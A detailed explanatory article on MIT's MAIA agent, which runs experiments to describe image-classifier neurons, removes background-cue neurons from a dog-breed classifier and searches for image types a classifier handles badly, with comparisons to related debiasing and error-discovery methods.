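# Finding spurious features and biases in image classifiers with Tamar Rott Shaham's MAIA

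## What MAIA is and how it runs an experiment

MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, is an AI system that runs experiments on other neural networks and describes in words how they behave. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what happens inside trained networks. Researchers at MIT presented MAIA, which works on image models, in 2024. They used it to describe parts of these models and for two practical tasks: removing cues that a classifier relies on by accident, and finding kinds of images that a classifier handles badly.

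An image classifier takes a picture and outputs a label. Developers mostly judge it by its accuracy on pictures that were not in its training data, but a high score can be misleading. If nearly every corgi in the training pictures stands in snow and nearly every dachshund in a jungle, a classifier can get most answers right from the background alone. It will keep scoring well as long as new pictures show each breed in its usual setting, but it may label a corgi in a jungle as a dachshund. In *Spawrious*, Lynch, Dovonon and colleagues (2023) built a set of computer-generated dog images that swaps the backgrounds in this way between the training and test pictures. They examined a classifier's mistakes and found that it relied on backgrounds.

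The snow is a spurious feature, a cue that goes with the right label in the training data but does not define it. Lynch and colleagues point out that such cues are not always harmful, since people use context too. They count a cue as harmful when it can trigger a label by itself, with no dog in the picture. A test set with swapped backgrounds would expose the fault, but somebody has to suspect the background first and then collect the pictures. MAIA is an attempt to automate both forming such suspicions and testing them.

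The subject model is the network under examination. A neuron is one unit of that network, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. One neuron may have high activations for stripes, another for dog faces. A class score is the subject model's output for one label, such as "Labrador retriever". An experimenter can study neurons and class scores in much the same way, by supplying an image and reading the resulting number.

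### From captions to experiments

Researchers usually find out what a neuron does by looking at its dataset exemplars, the real images that activate it most strongly. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues automated this with MILAN in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (2022). MILAN takes a neuron's top 15 images, keeps only the regions where the activation was high, and generates a phrase describing what those regions have in common. One of their examples is a neuron that activates on patches of grass near animals but not on grass alone.

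To pick a phrase d for a set of exemplars E, MILAN searches for the highest value of

log p(d | E) − λ log p(d).

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any neuron. The subtraction lowers the score of phrases that fit everything, and λ, which the researchers set to 0.2, controls by how much. They estimated both probabilities with models trained on about 60,000 human descriptions. The same team used the captions to find neurons that responded to text in the images, and deleting those neurons made a classifier more robust.

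MILAN, though, describes a neuron in one pass and never tests the description. Objects often appear together in photographs. A bow tie usually has a chin above it, for example, so fifteen pictures of people in formal dress can't show which of the two activates the neuron. To find out, an experimenter would make a picture containing only one of them.

*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham et al., 2023) let a language model choose its own experiments, but only with words and numbers. Its Automated Interpretability Agent investigated a hidden function by repeatedly picking inputs and reading the outputs. In one run, the hidden concept was road transport, and the function returned a value near 1 for related words. GPT-4 began with six everyday words, of which only "car" scored high, at 0.98. Over the next rounds it tried bicycle (0.41), airplane (0.001), bus (0.98), train (0.13), motorcycle (0.95)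 and helicopter (0.001), and it concluded that the function was selective for ground transportation vehicles. This is slightly too broad, because trains are ground transportation and "train" scored low.

The best agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately, partly because of the inputs it tried first. Schwettmann and colleagues saw that the agents tended to start with simple words like "apple" and "dog", which reveal nothing about a function that detects arachnology. On functions that detect a concept, GPT-4 succeeded 56% of the time with experiments alone and 89% when it was given a few example inputs, whether or not it also ran experiments. On functions that encode facts, such as a country's capital, it succeeded 74% of the time with examples alone, 78% with experiments alone, and 92% with both.

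*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, which combines the exemplars from MILAN with the test loop from the 2023 agent and adds the ability to view, generate and edit images. The equal first authors are Tamar Rott Shaham and Sarah Schwettmann, who were then a postdoc and a research scientist, respectively, at MIT's Computer Science and Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (CSAIL). Evan Hernandez, the first author of the MILAN paper, is a co-author, and MIT CSAIL lists Schwettmann, Jacob Andreas and Antonio Torralba on all three papers. Rott Shaham and colleagues presented MAIA at the machine-learning conference ICML on July 24, 2024.

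The agent's reasoning comes from a backbone model, a vision-language model that takes text and images as input and produces text. In 2024 this was OpenAI's GPT-4V. Backbone models and image generators have both improved greatly since then, so the paper's results show what such an agent could do with the models available that year.

### One run, step by step

A run begins with a question in plain English, such as what one neuron responds to. The backbone model receives the question and a manual specifying the Python functions it may call. The model has no special training for the job.

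The manual has two parts, each covering a class (in programming, a bundle of functions). The System class represents the neuron being studied, which is specified by the model's name, a layer and the neuron's number. It has a function that takes a list of images and returns the neuron's activation for each. The function also returns a copy of each image, darkened except for the region that activates the neuron most strongly. The Tools class contains the other functions MAIA uses in its experiments.

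MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, an article from July 2024, describes an experiment MAIA ran on one neuron. MAIA first called the dataset exemplars tool, which runs a large set of real photographs (the validation set of ImageNet, a standard image collection) through the subject model and returns the 15 that activate the neuron most. Rott Shaham and colleagues noticed that MAIA often started with this tool without being told to. For this neuron, the photographs showed people in formal attire and close-ups of their chins and necks. MAIA then listed facial expressions, chins and neckties as possible causes of the activation.

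MAIA tests each hypothesis by writing a short Python program, which an ordinary Python interpreter executes. The program can call an image generator (Stable Diffusion v1.5 in the 2024 version) with prompts that MAIA composes. This allows comparisons that photo collections are unlikely to offer, such as a bow tie on a pet and a bow tie on a child. It can also call an image editor, InstructPix2Pix, to change one thing in a picture and leave the rest alone. In the run that MIT CSAIL describes, adding a bow tie to an image of a human face increased the neuron's activation. Both versions included the face and chin, which suggests that the tie caused the increase.

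That inference depends on how accurate the edit is. The editor sometimes changed too much or too little, and it often failed to remove things, so the manual includes an instruction to phrase requests as replacements ("replace the bowtie with a plain shirt"). The editing tool in the published manual also generates the starting image from a prompt before editing it, so both images in such a comparison are synthetic, and real photographs enter a run only as exemplars.

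Once the numbers are back, MAIA also has to interpret the images, and if it has just proposed neckties, it may be too ready to see them. It can therefore pass images to a new instance of GPT-4V that has no record of the experiment. This instance describes the highlighted region in each image or summarizes what a group of images has in common. Rott Shaham and colleagues added this step to limit confirmation bias, though it did not eliminate the bias. They observed that MAIA used it when earlier hypotheses had failed or when the images were complicated.

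Every program ends by writing to an experiment log, and later steps can use only what MAIA chose to record there. MAIA then reads the new entries, revises its list of hypotheses and writes the next program. The instructions ask for both broad and narrow hypotheses and allow MAIA to repeat an experiment when the result is doubtful. They also include an odd rule that MAIA should update its hypotheses only if the new images produce higher activations than earlier ones did. Read literally, this means MAIA has no reason to change its hypotheses when an image that should have activated the neuron doesn't.

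The run has no set number of rounds and stops when MAIA judges that it has proved or disproved all its hypotheses. Human researchers doing the same job with the same tools took a median of seven interactions per neuron, and as many as 39 for hard ones. MAIA's final answer consists of a short label and a longer description. MAIA is instructed to be specific, with "dogs running on the grass" rather than just "dog", and to list everything the neuron responds to if it responds to several unrelated things. For the bow-tie neuron, a label like "chins and necks" would fit the exemplars but wouldn't explain the result of the edit.

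When the researchers removed either the exemplars or the generated images, MAIA's descriptions got worse on average. When they replaced Stable Diffusion with a stronger generator, DALL-E 3, the descriptions improved. They concluded that the tools limited MAIA more than its ability to use them did. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, later built a successor, SAIA, with a newer backbone and generator and a step in which the agent tests its own conclusion. *Automated interpretability and feature discovery in language models with agents* has since extended the approach to language models.

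### How informative the descriptions are

To score the descriptions against a known answer, Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 artificial neurons out of an object detector, each responding to concepts they had chosen, such as "tail" or "dog, if there is a leash". Crowdworkers saw the right answer beside two competing descriptions and picked the closer one. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons, and to that of a human expert with the same tools in 53%. Real neurons have no known correct description, so there the researchers measured whether a description helps people predict the neuron's behavior. Participants read a description and then chose which of four sets of images strongly activates the neuron. For neurons in ResNet-152, a standard classifier, they chose correctly 78.5% of the time with MAIA's descriptions, 66.0% with MILAN's and 85.5% with the experts'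 (chance is 25%). The order was the same in the other two models. In one of them, DINO, which learned from images without labels, the experts led MAIA by 81.2% to 67.4%. MAIA thus seems to nearly match experts on simple concepts that a detector can imitate, while on real neurons the experts still did better in 2024. Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), repeat an objection from earlier work that applies to these tests: it is not enough for an explanation to predict activations, and researchers should also intervene on the neuron and see what happens to the model.

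### From describing neurons to auditing a classifier

The dog-breed experiment partly answers that objection, because MAIA's verdicts determine which neurons a classifier may use. To adapt MAIA from describing neurons to this task, Rott Shaham and colleagues rewrote the instructions and pointed the System class at a different part of a different network. The class exposes neurons in the last layer of a small dog classifier, and MAIA has to determine whether each one activates for a single breed in every setting. In the search for biases, the System class exposes a class score instead of a neuron, and MAIA has to find situations in which the score drops although the object is still in the picture. The two tasks are so similar for MAIA that the instructions for the bias search still call the class score "a neuron".

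The loop and the tools stay the same, except that the exemplars for the dog classifier come from its own dog pictures instead of ImageNet. MILAN lacks this flexibility. It was trained only to caption highlighted regions, so when the researchers tried it on the dog classifier for comparison, they had to read its captions themselves and pick out the neurons that were about dogs.

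## Removing background cues from a dog-breed classifier

To test MAIA on spurious features, Rott Shaham and colleagues needed a classifier with a known fault, so they trained one on Spawrious, Lynch and colleagues' dataset of synthetic pictures of Labradors, corgis, bulldogs and dachshunds. Lynch's team generated the pictures with Stable Diffusion v1.4, using prompts that combine a breed with a coat color, a pose, a place and a time of day. Because the generator sometimes left out the dog, they captioned the pictures with a model and kept only those whose captions contained key words such as "dog".

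Spawrious comes in six versions. The MAIA experiment used O2O-Easy (O2O stands for "one-to-one", because each breed has its own main background).

| Breed | Main background in training | Background in the test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bulldog | desert | dirt |
| Labrador | dirt | desert |
| Dachshund | jungle | snow |
| Corgi | snow | jungle |

The training pictures come in two batches. Each breed has its own main background, which appears in 97% of its pictures in one batch and 87% in the other. The rest show the dog on a beach, where all four breeds appear equally often. The test has no beach pictures. It shows each breed on a background that was another breed's main background in training, so a classifier that relied only on the background would get every test picture wrong.

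The subject model is a ResNet-18, a small standard network. Rott Shaham's team trained it for one epoch (a single pass through the data) on 22,810 pictures and held back another 2,534 for validation. These numbers add up to the size of the two batches combined, so the validation set is presumably as skewed as the training set, with about 92% of the dogs on their main background and about 200 pictures of dogs on beaches.

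The network computes each class score as a weighted sum of the activations of the 512 neurons in its final layer. It labeled 73.1% of the test pictures correctly, so it mostly relied on the dogs. Some of its errors may be ordinary confusion between breeds, but the researchers give no score for dogs in their usual settings to compare against.

### From 512 neurons to 22

The procedure changes only the last step of the network, which turns the neurons' activations into class scores. Each neuron's activation for a given image stays the same.

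The researchers first cut the 512 neurons to 50 by fitting a logistic regression, a simple classifier, to the neurons' activations on the validation pictures. If z_j is the activation of neuron j, rescaled to have mean zero and variance one, the score for breed c is

b_c + Σ_j w_cj z_j,

and the fit chooses the constants b and the weights w that minimize

(prediction error) + λ Σ |w_cj|.

The second term is L1 regularization. Each weight adds a penalty proportional to its size, so the fit sets a weight to exactly zero unless the neuron improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. A larger λ leaves fewer neurons, and the researchers adjusted it until 50 had nonzero weights. These 50 neurons best separate the breeds in skewed pictures, where a snow detector is nearly as useful as a corgi detector. L1 regularization doesn't distinguish between these two kinds of neuron, so the researchers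 used MAIA to do it.

MAIA examined each of the 50 neurons in a separate run. It could view the neuron's exemplars from the skewed validation set and generate new pictures, then had to label the neuron SELECTIVE or SPURIOUS. A SELECTIVE neuron activates for one breed in every setting and does not activate even weakly for any other. A SPURIOUS neuron activates for several breeds, activates for one breed only in certain settings, or has an activation that depends on anything besides the dog. A neuron counts as active when the System class returns a picture with a highlighted region outlined in red.

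The instructions favor rejecting neurons. A neuron must be "perfectly selective" to pass, and MAIA should run more experiments if it sees any sign of a problem and lean toward SPURIOUS when unsure. This seems sensible, because losing one good neuron probably reduces accuracy only slightly, whereas a background neuron that passes could get a large weight when the researchers refit the classifier on skewed data.

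The SPURIOUS label is broader than the usual meaning of the word. A neuron that responds to short legs would activate for both corgis and dachshunds, so MAIA should reject it under these rules, even though short legs are a good clue to breed. The rules also still require MAIA to update its hypotheses only on higher activations, which is odd because the best evidence against a supposed corgi neuron may be an image of a corgi in a jungle that fails to activate it.

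Rott Shaham and colleagues found that MAIA often tested all four breeds in different environments. When a neuron's exemplars all had the same background, MAIA tested whether the neuron was responding to the background. It labeled 22 neurons SELECTIVE and 28 SPURIOUS. Given the broad definition of SPURIOUS, those 28 may not all be background detectors.

The researchers then fitted a new logistic regression to the 22 remaining neurons, using the same skewed validation pictures but this time without the penalty. "Removing" a spurious feature therefore means only that the final classifier no longer uses certain neurons. Those neurons still exist, and if any of the 22 carries background information, the new regression can use it.

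### Where the gain comes from

The February 2025 version of the paper reports the following accuracies on the test pictures. It includes two comparisons that were not in the first version, both based on MILAN, the earlier captioning method. In balanced data, every breed appears equally often with every background.

| How the neurons were chosen | Neurons | Penalty in the final fit | Balanced data | Test accuracy |
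| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original network | 512 | (no refit) | No | 0.731 |
| L1, top 50 | 50 | Yes | No | 0.779 |
| Random choice from the 50 | 22 | No | No | 0.705 ± 0.05 |
| L1, top 22 | 22 | Yes | No | 0.757 |
| MILAN captions of the 50 | 23 | No | No | 0.786 |
| MILAN procedure with GPT-4V captions | 23 | No | No | 0.690 |
| MAIA's choice from the 50 | 22 | No | No | 0.837 |
| L1, penalty tuned for accuracy | 147 | Yes | Yes | 0.830 |
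| L1, top 22 of all 512 | 22 | Yes | Yes | 0.865 |

With MAIA's neurons, the error rate fell from 26.9% to 16.3%, a drop of 10.6 percentage points. But using the 50 preselected neurons, before MAIA has done anything, already lowers it by 4.8 points. It's hard to know how much of the remaining 5.8 points to credit to MAIA's choices, because the 50-neuron classifier has an L1 penalty in its final fit and MAIA's doesn't. The same problem affects the comparison with the L1 top 22. An unpenalized fit on all 50 neurons would have separated the effect of MAIA's choices from that of the penalty, but the researchers don't report one.

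The random and MILAN rows are cleaner comparisons because they start from the same 50 neurons as MAIA, keep about as many and use the same unpenalized fit. MAIA's set scored 13.2 points higher than the average of 100 random sets of 22 neurons. If the ± 0.05 is the standard deviation across those sets, MAIA's result is about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and fewer than one random set in a hundred should do as well. MAIA's selection was therefore very probably better than chance, and having fewer neurons doesn't alone explain the gain.

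For the MILAN rows, the researchers ran no experiments on the neurons and kept only those with captions about dogs. MILAN's own captions gave 78.6% accuracy, 5.1 points below MAIA. Captions that GPT-4V wrote from the exemplars gave only 69.0%, slightly below the random average. MAIA also used GPT-4V for its reasoning, so access to that model can't by itself account for MAIA's result. However, some of the difference may come from the selection rule rather than the experiments. "About dogs" is a looser standard than "one breed in every setting", and a neuron that activates for bulldogs only in the desert could easily get a caption about dogs.

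The captions from GPT-4V led to a worse selection than MILAN's, which is odd because GPT-4V is a much more general model. One possible reason is that accuracy depends heavily on which 22 or 23 neurons are kept, as the spread of the random sets suggests. MAIA's lead over MILAN is about as large as that spread. The researchers report only one selection by MAIA, with no error bar, and a second pass over the same 50 neurons might well keep a somewhat different set. MAIA's lead over MILAN is therefore less certain than its lead over random choice.

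For the last two rows, the researchers drew ten balanced sets of 320 pictures each and averaged the results. Fitting 22 neurons to this data gave 86.5%, 2.8 points more than MAIA. Tuning the penalty for accuracy kept a median of 147 neurons and gave 83.0%, slightly less than MAIA. The paper fairly describes MAIA's accuracy as "approaching" that of fine-tuning on balanced data. These results also mean that a developer who can get a few hundred suitable pictures could have done at least about as well without running an agent 50 times.

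### How much MAIA knew in advance

Rott Shaham and colleagues write that they never specified the spurious correlations to MAIA, and nothing in the instructions links a breed to a background, such as corgis to snow. But the instructions name the four breeds and list five environments (beach, desert, muddy park, jungle and snow), which are exactly the five backgrounds in O2O-Easy. They also suggest testing "different dog breeds or background features". The researchers explain that they described the training images so that MAIA would not generate pictures unlike anything the network had seen, such as close-ups or other breeds. MAIA therefore started with the right hypothesis and only had to test it on each neuron. The experiment doesn't show whether MAIA would have found a cue that nobody had mentioned, such as a watermark in the corner.

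The researchers also stress that MAIA had no access to unbiased examples. It saw no balanced pictures from the dataset, but it could make its own counterexamples with an image generator, for instance by requesting a corgi in a jungle, a combination that the test contains. MAIA was given the generator largely for this purpose. A developer with the same list of breeds and places could use the same generator to make a few hundred balanced pictures and refit the last layer on them directly. The paper doesn't compare MAIA with this approach. That comparison would be the most useful one to add, because it would show whether MAIA's judgments contribute anything beyond the pictures.

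The image generator was also unusually well suited to this dataset. MAIA used Stable Diffusion v1.5, and the training and test images came from version 1.4. The researchers note that these are distinct models, but they are closely related, and a classifier trained on real photographs might respond less predictably to generated images of dogs.

The evidence also comes from only one network and one version of Spawrious. In the many-to-many versions, Lynch and colleagues tied pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds, and a ResNet-18 with ordinary training reached only 47.0% accuracy on the hardest one. Rott Shaham's team reports no MAIA results on these versions.

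### Removing spurious features without an agent

Some methods deal with the problem during training. Lynch and colleagues tested six training methods on O2O-Easy, also with a ResNet-18. Ordinary training reached 72.2%, close to the 73.1% of MAIA's subject model. CORAL, which penalizes differences in the network's feature statistics between the two training batches, reached 83.9%. CausIRL and MMD-AAE reached 84.2% and 82.9%, while GroupDRO and IRM did worse than ordinary training. The best of these scores are about level with MAIA's 83.7% on the same breed and background pairings. The comparison isn't exact, because Lynch's team started from weights learned on ImageNet and tuned the settings carefully. These methods also require training the whole network and knowing which batch each picture came from. The share of beach pictures differs between the batches, which is a hint that the background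 is unreliable. MAIA's procedure works on a finished network and doesn't use that hint.

Last-layer retraining is closer to what MAIA does. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, freeze a trained network and refit its last layer on balanced data. They assume that the network has already learned useful features of the object and that only their weights are wrong. The balanced rows in the results table come from a reduced version of this method. Kirichenko's team combines models fitted to several balanced samples, whereas Rott Shaham's team used only one sample per fit, so the full method might have beaten MAIA by more.

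Balanced data is hard to get because someone has to know the spurious feature and label it in enough pictures. Bender, Delzer and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* that such labels are often unavailable. They add that rare combinations may have too few pictures to represent the variety within them, and that each further spurious feature splits the data into smaller groups.

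Bender and colleagues generate the missing pictures by altering an image until the classifier changes its answer. A person or an automatic judge then decides whether the object has changed too. Suppose a classifier associates blond hair with women. Changing a picture of a blond woman until the classifier answers "not blond" may produce a blond man. The hair is still blond, so they add the picture to the training data with its original label and retrain the classifier. The method needs a suitable image generator and a judge who knows the subject, but nobody has to name the spurious feature beforehand. They report better results than the alternatives on five datasets, including microscope images of tissue, with the largest gains where data were scarce and the spurious correlation was strong.

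Two methods from 2026 avoid retraining, but they were tested on other datasets, so their scores cannot be ranked against MAIA's. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) found that the best methods on one benchmark can do poorly on another, and they advise developers to choose a method using the benchmark most similar to their own problem. The MAIA experiment also reports average accuracy, while research in this area usually reports worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on whichever combination of label and spurious feature the classifier handles worst.

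Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, edit CLIP, a model that represents pictures and text in a shared space, without using any images. They split the weight matrices of CLIP's attention heads (the parts that move information between regions of an image) into separate directions and find words that match each one. They then use a language model to identify which directions are relevant to the task, and set the strength of the background directions to zero. On Waterbirds, a dataset of birds on land and water backgrounds that often don't suit the species, this raised overall accuracy from 73.5% to 82.7% and worst-group accuracy from 47.9% to 70.6%. Deleting the same number of directions at random made both slightly worse. As in the MAIA experiment, somebody first had to decide that backgrounds were the problem. The method also needs CLIP's link between pictures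 and words, which an ordinary classifier such as the ResNet-18 lacks.

Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026), in *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, try to find the spurious feature without being told where to look. They start with held-out pictures that have ordinary class labels and break the network's activations down into about ten recurring patterns per class. For each misclassified picture, they calculate how the activations would have to change to correct the answer. Suppose the network misses a waterbird. If the correction adds a "sea" pattern, the network was probably relying on the sea to recognize waterbirds. If the network mistakes a landbird for a waterbird, the correction should remove the same pattern. The bias score of pattern k is

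S_k = ½ (A_k + R_k),

where A_k is the net share of missed members of the class for which the correction switches the pattern on, and R_k is the net share of pictures wrongly assigned to the class for which it switches the pattern off. The researchers suppress every pattern that scores above 0.55.

On Waterbirds, this raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8%, averaged over ten training runs. On CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits in which hair color correlates with gender, it rose from 43.4% to 53.8%. Results on colored digits were mixed, and suppressing patterns in a network that had no color bias made it less accurate. Vitry and colleagues cite higher worst-group accuracies for last-layer retraining, 92.9% on Waterbirds and 88.3% on CelebA. The Waterbirds figure comes from a larger network than theirs, but they attribute the gap to the supervision that retraining requires.

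The method from Vitry and colleagues works best when the classifier makes many mistakes on the held-out pictures. If those pictures have the same skew as the training data, a biased classifier may make few mistakes, and for such cases they suggest targeted stress tests. An agent with an image generator can create its own test pictures that pair breeds with unusual backgrounds.

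## Finding the kinds of images a classifier handles badly

In its second practical task, MAIA had to find out which pictures of a given object a classifier handles badly. Rott Shaham's team used ResNet-152, which was trained on ImageNet photographs to choose among 1,000 labels. Unlike the dog classifier, ResNet-152 had no fault planted by the team. MAIA studies one label at a time, without changing the network, and then describes in writing any bias it finds.

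### One label in place of a neuron

The network computes a raw score f_k for every label k and converts the scores into probabilities. For label c, the probability is

p_c = exp(f_c) / Σ_k exp(f_k).

Rott Shaham and colleagues connected the System class to the raw score of one label, but the class returns that label's probability to MAIA. The probability of "Labrador retriever" depends on all 1,000 raw scores, so it falls when the Labrador score falls, but also when another breed's score rises. MAIA gets only this one number, so it can't determine which other label has gained, or whether "Labrador retriever" is still the most probable label.

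The prompt contains the label and an instruction to find settings in which the classifier gives pictures of the object a relatively low probability, or to find a clear preference for part of the class. It also lists some types of bias to look for, including gender, ethnicity, context and breed. These hints are much broader than the list of five backgrounds in the dog-breed experiment. Gender and ethnicity can matter only for labels whose pictures include people, for instance wearing or holding the object. MAIA then runs its usual loop until it is confident enough to state the bias.

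The prompt also keeps the rule about updating hypotheses only after higher activations, which is poorly suited to a search for low scores. Suppose a yellow Labrador gets a probability of 0.95 and a black one then gets 0.40 (invented numbers). The lower score reveals the weakness, but the rule tells MAIA to leave its hypotheses unchanged. The logging tool also favors high activations, since it can add an instruction to continue experimenting when activations are below a threshold. MAIA did report a weakness in classifying Labradors, so either GPT-4V didn't follow the rule strictly or it happened to test the darker dogs first.

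### Black Labradors and flagpoles

For the label "Labrador retriever", MIT CSAIL reports that MAIA found that the network is likely to misclassify pictures of black Labradors, which suggests that it favors yellow coats. For "flagpole", MAIA found no bias, since the network behaved uniformly on the pictures MAIA tried.

Rott Shaham and colleagues call this work a preliminary demonstration on the project page. In the paper, they call it exploratory and say that it finds "only broad failure categories". They show results for several ImageNet labels, but they don't report an error rate for black or yellow Labradors, a count of true and false findings, or a check on real photographs. The Labrador result is therefore best treated as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

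The flagpole result needs just as much caution. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, found that several ImageNet classifiers label photographs of US flags "flagpole" even when no pole is visible. They had split a network's last-layer activations into components for each label, and a researcher inspected the ten most suspicious for each. This took about 45 seconds a label, or 13 hours in all. After a second person checked the results, 322 spurious features across 233 labels remained.

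For each of 100 of these features, Neuhaus and colleagues then collected 75 real photographs that show the feature without the object. They measured how well a classifier's probabilities separate these photographs from real pictures of the object. A perfect score is 1, and the listed models trained only on the standard 1,000-label ImageNet averaged between 0.63 and 0.88. They chose only photographs that had already fooled at least two of four classifiers, so the scores don't measure how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use. Models first trained on a larger version of ImageNet did better on average but still had trouble with flagpoles, even though that version has a separate label for flags.

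ResNet-152 may not share the fault, although Neuhaus and colleagues attribute such faults mainly to the training data rather than to particular networks. Even if it does, MAIA's finding could still be correct for the failures it looked for, which were low scores on pictures that contain a flagpole. The flag problem is a high score on pictures without one. A prompt about only the first kind of failure gives MAIA little reason to look for the second.

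The tools may also have hidden a bias. If the network relies on flags, its score should drop for a bare pole. But Rott Shaham and colleagues give "a flagpole without a flag" as an example of a request that Stable Diffusion sometimes got wrong. If the generator added a flag anyway, the score would stay high and the network would seem unbiased. The researchers' general warning that a lack of evidence from MAIA "is not evidence of absence" applies here. Image generators have improved since 2024, so this failure is less likely now.

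### Low scores, wrong labels and unfairness

"Bias" can mean a lower score, a wrong label or unfair treatment of people here. MAIA measures scores, and a lower score doesn't prove that the label is wrong or that people are treated unfairly.

Suppose the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.55 for a black Labrador and 0.95 for a yellow one. It labels both correctly, because no other label can exceed 0.45 for the black dog. If the black dog gets 0.30 instead, the label is still correct if the remaining 0.70 is spread thinly over the other 999 labels, but wrong if "flat-coated retriever" gets 0.40. MAIA receives 0.30 in both cases. A low probability therefore can't support the claim "likely to be misclassified" unless somebody also checks which label has the highest probability.

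*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) lists flat-coated, curly-coated, golden and Chesapeake Bay retrievers as ImageNet labels separate from the Labrador. A black Labrador looks similar to a flat-coated retriever, which is usually black. But yellow Labradors also have a look-alike, the golden retriever, so a similar breed can't by itself explain a difference in scores between the two coats. If a generated picture of a "black Labrador" looks more like a flat-coated retriever, though, the network may be right to give it a low score.

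A search for wrong labels has to record the label the classifier gives. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (2023) does this with generated images. It combines attributes such as viewpoint, color, weather and background, and ranks the combinations by a risk score. For black minivans seen from the front in the rain with people in the background, the risk score for the label "police van" is 0.151. This result is more useful to an auditor than a low minivan score because it shows both the condition and the mistake.

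Whether a mistake is unfair depends on whom it affects and how. Mislabeling a black Labrador harms nobody in most uses. The same 2023 work also lists cases in which classifiers label generated pictures of people "ape", including pictures generated from a description of an old African man. This is degrading even if it happens rarely. Other unfairness is a difference in error rates, and to find it an auditor needs results for each group of people. MAMMOth's *Our Analysis*, which presents examples from a fairness toolkit, describes a check on whether benefits such as accuracy are equal across population groups, including combinations such as Black women. MIT CSAIL presents MAIA's bias search as a way to help uncover potential fairness issues, and it might do so, but the Labrador and flagpole results aren't about people.

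### Confirming a finding

To confirm the Labrador finding, an auditor would first count correct labels instead of using the score. Suppose the network correctly labels 6 of 10 black Labradors and 9 of 10 yellow ones. That gap of 30 percentage points comes from only five errors, four of them on black dogs.

Fisher's exact test measures how often chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven. If coat color made no difference, the five errors would be a random choice from the 20 pictures, and the probability that exactly four fall on black dogs is

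C(10,4) × C(10,1) / C(20,5) = 2,100 / 15,504 ≈ 0.135,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The probability that all five fall on black dogs is about 0.016. Adding the two equally uneven splits in the other direction gives p ≈ 0.30. A network with no preference at all would produce such a gap in nearly a third of these tests.

| Invented example | Black Labradors correct | Yellow Labradors correct | p |
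| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 pictures of each | 6 | 9 | 0.30 |
| 100 pictures of each | 60 | 90 | below 0.00001 |

With 100 pictures of each, the same rates would be strong evidence of a real difference, and the auditor could estimate that difference at roughly 19 to 41 percentage points. MIT CSAIL acknowledges that MAIA sometimes draws conclusions from minimal evidence, so the number of pictures is worth checking in any run. An agent can build up larger samples over several rounds, and Li and colleagues made this easier in SAIA by letting experiments use variables from earlier ones.

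The test needs new pictures, because the ones that led to the hypothesis are bound to fit it. An agent that tries many hypotheses will also find some differences by chance. If it tests 20 independent hypotheses and none of them is true, the chance that at least one gives p below 0.05 is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The pictures should also be independent of each other, since 100 small edits of one generated dog provide much less evidence than 100 different dogs.

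A low p-value shows only that the two sets of pictures differ, and coat color may not be the reason. If most of the black dogs are in dim rooms and most of the yellow ones are in sunny parks, the lighting may be the cause. The auditor should match the sets for background, lighting, pose and the size of the dog in the frame. Editing only the coat can help, if the edit works.

Finally, the auditor should repeat the test on real photographs, which the network will presumably have to label in use. The labels on these photographs can also be wrong. *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) reports on an expert-assisted review of the labels for weasels, minks, polecats and black-footed ferrets. Many were wrong, in both the training and the validation pictures, mostly because the labelers had confused these four animals. If some of the "black Labradors" in a test set are really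 flat-coated retrievers, the network will seem to fail on black Labradors when it is right. Somebody who knows the breeds should check the labels, ideally without seeing the network's answers.

### Starting from labeled photographs

Another family of methods, slice discovery, starts from real labeled images and looks for what the model's mistakes have in common. A slice is a subgroup of images that fit one description and on which the model does badly. Older methods such as Domino and FACTS group images by their internal representations, so it can be unclear what the images in a group have in common. HiBug2 tags the images and searches for combinations of tags that go with errors.

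Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, start with hypotheses in words, as MAIA does. Their method is mainly for object detectors, which have to locate objects as well as name them. A language model first lists conditions that are likely to be difficult, such as "bicycle at night". A vision-language model also describes objects in a sample of the images, and the language model turns recurring details into further hypotheses. The vision-language model then decides how well each object fits each hypothesis. If z_yes and z_no are its raw scores for answering "yes" and "no", the match is

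c = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no)).

The researchers keep a hypothesis if errors become more common as c rises. They sort the objects with c above 0.5 by c, fit a line to the errors within a sliding window, and require the steepest slope to be above 0.2. This seems likely to let some chance findings through, since it picks the steepest of many windows and a window may hold as few as five objects. They also tried a stricter test based on rank correlation and statistical significance, which performed about equally well and still did well after they corrected for the number of hypotheses.

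Zhang and colleagues measured how many of their findings were true, a check the ResNet-152 experiment lacks. Three computer vision researchers defined 21 weaknesses of common object detectors, and annotators spent 1,500 hours marking examples of these and of similar weaknesses in image segmentation. *GH-ESD* produced 102 slices for the detectors. A language model judged that 74% of them matched a known weakness and that together they covered 90% of the known weaknesses. HiBug2 produced 3,666 slices, of which 36% were judged to match, and they covered 71% of the known weaknesses. The researchers had removed all errors outside the known weaknesses from the benchmark, so results on ordinary data would probably be worse. On the classification datasets Waterbirds and CelebA, the ten images that *GH-ESD* ranked highest for each known weak subgroup all belonged to that subgroup.

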